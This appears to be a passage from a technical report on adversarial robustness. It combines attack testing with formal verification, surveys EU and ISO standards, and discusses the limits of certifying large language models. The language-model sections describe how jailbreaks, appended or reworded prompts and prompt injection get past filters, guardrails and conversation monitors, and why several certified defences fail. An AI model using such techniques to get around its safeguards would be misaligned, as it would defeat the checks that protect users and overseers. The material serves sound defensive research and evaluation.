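which requires q to be above 0.35. If attackers alter fewer than about a third of the inputs, the teacher is the better choice on average, however fragile it is.

Average accuracy is a poor guide where a single mistake can do great harm or where attackers can choose when to attack. An attacker needs to get only one version of a malicious file past the detector. A certified network may be worth using in such a system despite its extra errors, provided the system can handle those errors safely.

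Goodfellow and Papernot also asked, but did not settle, whether any network can be both fully robust and fully accurate. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all classification algorithms are equally accurate on new inputs when averaged over every possible dataset. The theorem may not apply to adversarial examples, because that average includes datasets in which a tiny change to an input changes its true class. If no network can be both, that would limit how high certified accuracy can go, but certified accuracy would still be worth measuring.

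### Budgets and real attackers

A real attacker may rotate an image or cover part of it, and neither change fits within a small L∞ budget. Goodfellow and Papernot conceded that the usual regions around an input are "somewhat arbitrary". Researchers choose small regions because people agree that every image inside them should have the same class, but the full region where this holds is probably larger and less regular. Nobody can list all the natural inputs around which a network should be stable.

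This objection is correct, but it applies equally to accuracy under attack, because the attacks stay within the same budget. Leaving out the proofs would therefore not solve the problem. Both kinds of result depend on the budget being realistic, but an attack result also depends on the attacker's skill and effort. A certificate has the advantage of holding within the budget whatever the attacker knows and however long they search.

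It is better to choose a region that suits the application. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), an international standard, gives the example of a picture of a car that the network must still classify as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. This property is local because it concerns one picture. A global property covers every valid input. Global properties are practical when each input variable has a meaning, as in ACAS Xu, but not for pictures of cars, because no one can write down a range of pixel values that contains all such pictures and nothing else.

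Some changes, such as dirt on a lens, are hard to describe as a mathematical region. Developers can still use attacks to test a network against these changes, but they should report the results separately because there is no lower bound to compare them with.

### A combined procedure

A developer can combine the two methods in six steps:

1. Fix the threat model. State the allowed changes, what the attacker knows, which answers count as errors, and which version of the network and its software will run.
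2. Run adaptive attacks on every correctly classified image. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds.
3. Run a verifier on the survivors, starting with fast bounds and branching only where these fail.
4. Return the undecided images to both the attacks and the verifier, with more time and with any clues from the first round.
5. Run every counterexample on the deployed code, and attack the certified images there too.
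6. Report how many images are proved, broken and undecided, along with the time limits and the programs used.

Some verifiers already work partly in this order. NNV, which entered the 2025 verification competition, first tries a fixed number of sample inputs. If none violates the property, it computes loose bounds, then tighter ones, and finally attempts an exact analysis where possible. The competition uses standard file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. If a developer publishes both files, others can repeat the proof with a different verifier.

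The one-input network shows how a verifier can help an attack. At ε = 1, PGD never moves from the clean input, and CROWN with its usual slope gives the bound

m(x) ≥ −x

This bound is negative for positive x, so CROWN returns "unknown". The bound is lowest at x = 1, and running the network there gives a margin of −0.25. This is the failure that PGD missed. At ε = 0.9, where the network is robust, running it at the bound's lowest point finds no failure, and the verifier has to branch.

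Repeating these rounds does not bias the result, because a valid certificate or adversarial example permanently settles whether the network is robust on that image. Repeating a statistical test until it succeeds, by contrast, will eventually produce a false positive. The developer can therefore continue for as long as the computing budget allows. However, changing the test images or the perturbation budget after seeing the results could bias the result, because the developer could then pick whichever combination looked best.

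A counterexample from the verifier may not cause an error in the deployed code, for instance because of rounding. The image then goes back to the undecided group, since nobody has broken it or proved it safe. If an attack on the deployed code breaks a certified image, the developer has to find the cause before relying on the verifier's other certificates.

### An invented case

Suppose a company has built a network that recognises road signs. It draws 1,000 test images at random and allows changes of up to 2/255 to each colour value. The network classifies 900 images correctly. The attacks fail on 600 of these, and the verifier certifies 450 of those 600. Robust accuracy on this set is therefore between 45% and 60%.

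The company then spends more computing time on the 150 undecided images, which proves 60 more and breaks 40:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 100 | 100 |
| Broken | 300 | 340 |
| Undecided | 150 | 50 |
| Proved | 450 | 510 |
| Robust accuracy on these images | 45% to 60% | 51% to 56% |

If the certificates are true, these limits are certain for the 1,000 images. For new images from the same source, the company also has to allow for chance in which images it drew. The usual 95% margin for a share p of n images is

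1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

which is 3.1 points for both 51% and 56%. Robust accuracy on new images is then between about 48% and 59%. Even if the company settled all 50 undecided images, the range would still be about 6 points wide. Reducing the sampling error to 1 point either way would take about 9,600 images, all of which the company would have to attack and verify.

The results support this claim:

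> Version 1.0 of the network classified 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn road-sign images correctly. For changes of at most 2/255 to each colour value, the verifier proved that 510 of these answers stay the same. Attacks with full knowledge of the network, together with the verifier, found adversarial examples for 340 of the other correctly classified images, and all 340 also caused errors in the deployed code. The remaining 50 were still undecided after one hour each. Robust accuracy is between 51% and 56% on these images and, with 95% confidence, between 48% and 59% on new images from the same source. The proofs assume exact arithmetic. The company has not tested larger changes, rotations, stickers or other cameras.

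The company also has to calculate certified accuracy over the whole test set. The 510 certified images are 51% of the test set, 57% of the correctly classified images and 91% of those that survived the attacks, but only the 51% is certified accuracy. The company can't advertise a robust accuracy of 56% either, because that is only the highest value consistent with the evidence.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

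Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems and mentions adversarial examples. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires providers to include measures against such inputs "where appropriate" and to ensure a level of cybersecurity that suits the risks. The article does not prescribe attack tests or proofs.

The article's terms also differ from those of researchers. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, while its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions for use. Since the article does not name the metrics, a provider could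 apparently declare only clean accuracy.

These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

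The details will come from technical standards. These are voluntary, but according to the European Commission, providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they announced measures to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

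CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also called prEN 18282, is the draft that deals with adversarial examples. Its chapter on verification and testing has a section on adversarial testing, with headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker knows. It has no heading for formal methods, and the draft's introduction disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", without giving a norm or a budget.

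In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed prEN 18282 as under development. A separate European standard on robustness is at an earlier stage. DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the starting date of its *AI trustworthiness framework* project.

### Other standards and aviation

ISO/IEC 24029-2 takes the opposite approach to the European draft. It states that statistics can demonstrate robustness but only formal analysis can prove it, and it describes formal methods as a complement to other methods. An analysis under the standard ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Anyone who uses the standard to check that a network's answers are stable must state the input range, the output range and the property they expect to hold. They may compare two networks only if both perform the same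 task and are checked over the same inputs and for the same objective. The standard only explains how to carry out a proof and does not require anyone to attempt one.

The European committee responsible for prEN 18282 also helped prepare ISO/IEC 24029-2, so it had a method for proofs that it could use. But the draft of prEN 18282 does not make any other standard binding.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. It provides a common vocabulary for attacks and defences but imposes no requirements.

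The Omnibus amended the EU's separate aviation safety regulation so that new rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. Those requirements include Article 15, so the amendment by itself adds no duty to run attacks or produce proofs.

| Document | Attack tests | Proofs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not specified | Not specified | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
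| prEN 18282 | Yes | No heading for them | Draft of a voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Not its subject | Method for producing them | Voluntary standard |
| NIST taxonomy | No requirement | No requirement | Voluntary guidance |
| EU aviation regulation, as amended | Not specified | Not specified | Binding on those who write the detailed rules |

None of these documents requires both attacks and proofs. Many providers could not obey a law that demanded proofs for every high-risk system, because current verifiers cannot handle systems such as large language models. But prEN 18282 already lets providers use other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify this in their technical documentation. Regulators could treat proofs the same way. Providers of small networks would report certified accuracy alongside accuracy under attack, and other providers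 would have to explain why they cannot.

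## Models too large to verify

Developers cannot prove that a large language model is robust in general, because no verifier can handle the whole network and there is no agreed formal definition of a harmful answer to replace the negative margin. They can still prove narrower claims about certain edits to a prompt, the possible answers to one prompt, or what the surrounding system allows the model to do.

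### Size and definition

The largest image classifier in α,β-CROWN's 2025 competition results, VGG-16, has 138 million weights. Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from 2024, has about 500 times as many, and the largest open models are bigger. The gap is wider for transformers, the design behind language models. α,β-CROWN left 37.5% of problems undecided on vision transformers with about 70,000 weights, about a millionth as many as Llama has.

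Text generation adds another difficulty. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that existing verifiers assume a network always gives the same output for the same input. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible answers of 32 tokens.

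A perturbation budget and a margin together define robustness for image classifiers, but neither carries over to prompts. People who attack a language model do not need to hide their changes, so the size of a change has no natural limit. The margin does not carry over because, as Wadhwa and colleagues write, properties such as harmfulness have "no complete formal specification". Researchers therefore choose an oracle, a program that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and prove statements about its labels. *Lumos* (2025) presents a language for specifying model behaviour, but it also leaves the judgement of safety to an external tool.

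Robustness is easier to define for models that interpret pictures. Such a model should describe a barely altered picture as it described the original, which is close to the usual definition of robustness. Current models often fail this test. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used existing attack methods to mislead commercial models with small image changes. In two groups of tests, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help here, because the model has misread the picture and gives the answer it would normally give for what it detects.

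### How researchers test language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks that broke or substantially weakened twelve published language-model defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues judge the adaptive evaluation of such defences to be "strictly worse" than it was for adversarial examples a decade earlier. Most designers reuse a fixed list of old attack prompts, or run a general-purpose attack with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. The comparison slightly overstates how good the earlier evaluations were, since Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no designers of image defences ran adaptive attacks in 2017. But even FGSM computed new adversarial examples for the network under test instead of reusing old ones.

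A failed automated attack is also weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image classifiers. On a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. On small image networks, by contrast, automated attacks came within a few percent of the true minimum distance to an adversarial example.

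Some evaluations also credit a defence with another component's work. Many systems put a guardrail, a separate program that screens prompts, in front of a model that can itself refuse. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many refusals came from each. The same guardrail's share was:

- 0% when the harmful request arrived in a form that the guardrail does not read
- 41% to 45% when the guardrail read what an attacker would actually send
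- 99% when the evaluation showed the guardrail the plain request behind the attack, which no deployed guardrail would see

A paper that reports only total refusals would describe all three settings the same way. For a different defence, removing the unrealistic access cut the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3, which was no longer statistically significant.

### Certificates for edited prompts

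Adding tokens to a harmful prompt can stop a safety filter from recognising it, and there are far too many possible additions to search. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoid the search by erasing the added tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

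If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt P, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests is P itself. Erase-and-check therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter flags P. Its certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, which was 92% on 520 prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 prompts with a smaller classifier. Those 120 prompts came from the same collection as the classifier's training prompts, so the 100% may not hold for other kinds of requests.

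The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of them added, the method needs:

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

A filter that rejected every prompt would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so this rate means little without the share of safe prompts that get through. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end of each prompt, that share was 97% for Llama 2 and 98% for the smaller classifier.

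The certificate covers the filter's label, not the language model's answer. It does not apply to a harmful prompt that the filter fails to recognise even before the attacker changes it, or to one that the attacker rewords instead of extending.

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing to text. It runs the model on several copies of the prompt, each with random character changes, and follows the majority. If each copy independently resists an attack with probability 0.8, a majority of 11 copies resists it 98.8% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, the majority resists only 25% of the time, so the vote makes the system less safe than a single copy would be.

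SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing the attack to succeed after k changes with some small probability. Neither assumption can be checked for an unseen attack. The image certificate of Cohen and colleagues is much stronger in this respect because it assumes nothing about the attack except its size.

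Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences, three of them with formal guarantees, on models with 14 to 35 billion weights. The 100 attack prompts were in ordinary language, with no short added section that a defence could remove or disturb, so the guarantees for edited prompts were still true but did not apply. One of the three guaranteed defences monitors whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues gave it a decision rule with a proof of near-optimal detection speed, but it flagged only 12% of the successful attacks. The proof assumes that messages look suspicious on average once an attack has begun, which was often not the case in these attacks.

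A certificate for text can also rest on a faulty proof. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the model many versions of a prompt, each keeping a random subset of its tokens, and take a majority vote. They recommend keeping 70% and report that the vote is then certified against 14 to 15 changed tokens on average. But a single changed token appears in 70% of the versions. If it flips all of those votes, it flips the majority, so the votes alone cannot certify even one change.

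The error is in the last step of the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a version contains none of the changed tokens. The leading answer can lose up to 1 − ρ of the votes and the other answer can gain as many, so the lead has to be larger than

2(1 − ρ) = 2 − 2ρ

The theorem requires only a lead larger than 1 − 2ρ. Under the correct condition, the defence could certify at most six changes when it keeps 10% of the tokens, since 0.9⁷ is less than one half. At that setting the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens. Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence cut one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result does not depend on the theorem, but it does not guarantee robustness.

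### Bounds on the answers to one prompt

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, searches the possible answers to a fixed prompt. It keeps a tree of partial answers with their probabilities and always extends the most probable one. When an answer is complete, the oracle labels it acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the unacceptable ones 0.10. The other 0.20 is unexplored, so the model gives an acceptable answer with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90. The range can only narrow as the search continues, and it is valid whenever the search stops.

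Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving an acceptable answer, and risky otherwise. They ran 300 prompts for each of two tasks, with answers of up to 32 tokens. Each prompt combined a difficult request with instructions designed to provoke a bad answer, so the results do not describe ordinary use.

| Model | Weights | Toxic language: safe / risky / undecided | Insecure code: safe / risky / undecided |
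|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 142 / 54 / 104 | 54 / 103 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 1 / 281 / 18 | 59 / 117 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 0 / 262 / 38 | 19 / 120 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 74 / 93 / 133 | 57 / 97 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 1 / 279 / 20 | 25 / 155 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes, even though the networks have roughly 30 to 500 times as many weights as VGG-16. BEAVER runs the network without analysing its layers, so its running time depends mainly on how many probable answers there are. That number grows quickly with answer length, and Wadhwa and colleagues describe handling longer answers as the main unsolved problem.

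BEAVER's guarantee is narrow because it covers many outputs but only one prompt, so changing a single word requires a new calculation. An image certificate, by contrast, covers many inputs with one output each. A prompt that counts as safe under BEAVER can also produce an unacceptable answer up to one time in ten. At that rate, someone who sends it 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer.

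Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also search the tree of possible answers to one prompt, but they look for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total is a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Like a successful attack, it can show that a model is unsafe, but it cannot establish safety.

### Guarantees from the design of the system

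Assistants that read email or web pages face prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that limits the damage even if the attacker fools a model.

CaMeL splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a security policy.

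Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a meeting date in an email and add it to a calendar. The email can supply a false date, but it can't make the assistant delete files, because the program has no step that deletes them. If the software is correct, this holds whatever the second model outputs. The proof therefore does not depend on the size of the network, and the property is easy to define because it concerns actions rather than the meaning of an answer.

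CaMeL does not guarantee that the extracted information is true, and someone has to write a policy that correctly specifies which actions to forbid. The restrictions also make the assistant less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for assistants, the system completed 77%, compared with 84% without the defence.

### Proofs about small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then used computer-assisted proofs to put a lower bound on the models' accuracy over all possible lists. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, few enough for a computer to check them all. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the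 network finds the answer.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no clear pattern, which the explanations didn't account for. A short proof has to assume the worst about each error, and these allowances add up. The paper shows that such proofs are possible for tiny networks on a task with an exact right answer, but it doesn't show that they can scale.

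### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not

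The best argument for formal guarantees is that tests cannot cover situations nobody thought to test, and that this is too little assurance for a system whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe. A proof would cover every situation in the world model, and outsiders could examine its assumptions.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson responds that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Proving that a system will not harm people's health, for instance, would require an accurate model of human biology and detailed measurements of its current state. Dickson argues that nobody can supply these for the threats that matter most, and that advanced AI is unlikely to change this in time.

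Experience with much smaller proofs supports him. Rounding alone made some certified networks behave differently from their mathematical description, and a model of human health would leave out far more than rounding. Even the proofs for ACAS Xu cover only the networks' advice, not whether aircraft collide. But his objection applies much less to a narrow specification such as "text in an email cannot trigger a payment", which needs almost no model of the world. Proofs of that kind are available now, but nobody is close to proving that a general-purpose model will never harm anyone.

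### What attack results alone can support

Attack results alone can put an upper limit on a model's robustness but no lower limit above zero. Suppose testers try to get harmful answers to 500 requests and succeed with 40. At least 8% of these requests then have a working attack. The other 460 may also have working attacks that the testers didn't find, so the developer can't conclude that the model is "92% robust".

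The developer should report who or what judged the answers, along with the threat model and time limits that any robustness claim needs. An automated judge can be wrong, so people should check the answers it labels as successful attacks and a sample of the rest.

Random sampling can instead bound how often a model gives harmful answers in ordinary use. If the model gives one answer to each of 3,000 prompts drawn at random from such use, and every answer is harmless, the rate of harmful answers in that use is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Attackers do not pick their prompts at random, so this bound does not apply to the rate they could achieve.

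When only part of a system has a guarantee, the developer should state exactly what that guarantee covers. For erase-and-check, the developer could claim that the filter still flags a given share of known harmful prompts after someone adds up to 20 tokens at the end, but not that the model resists attacks.
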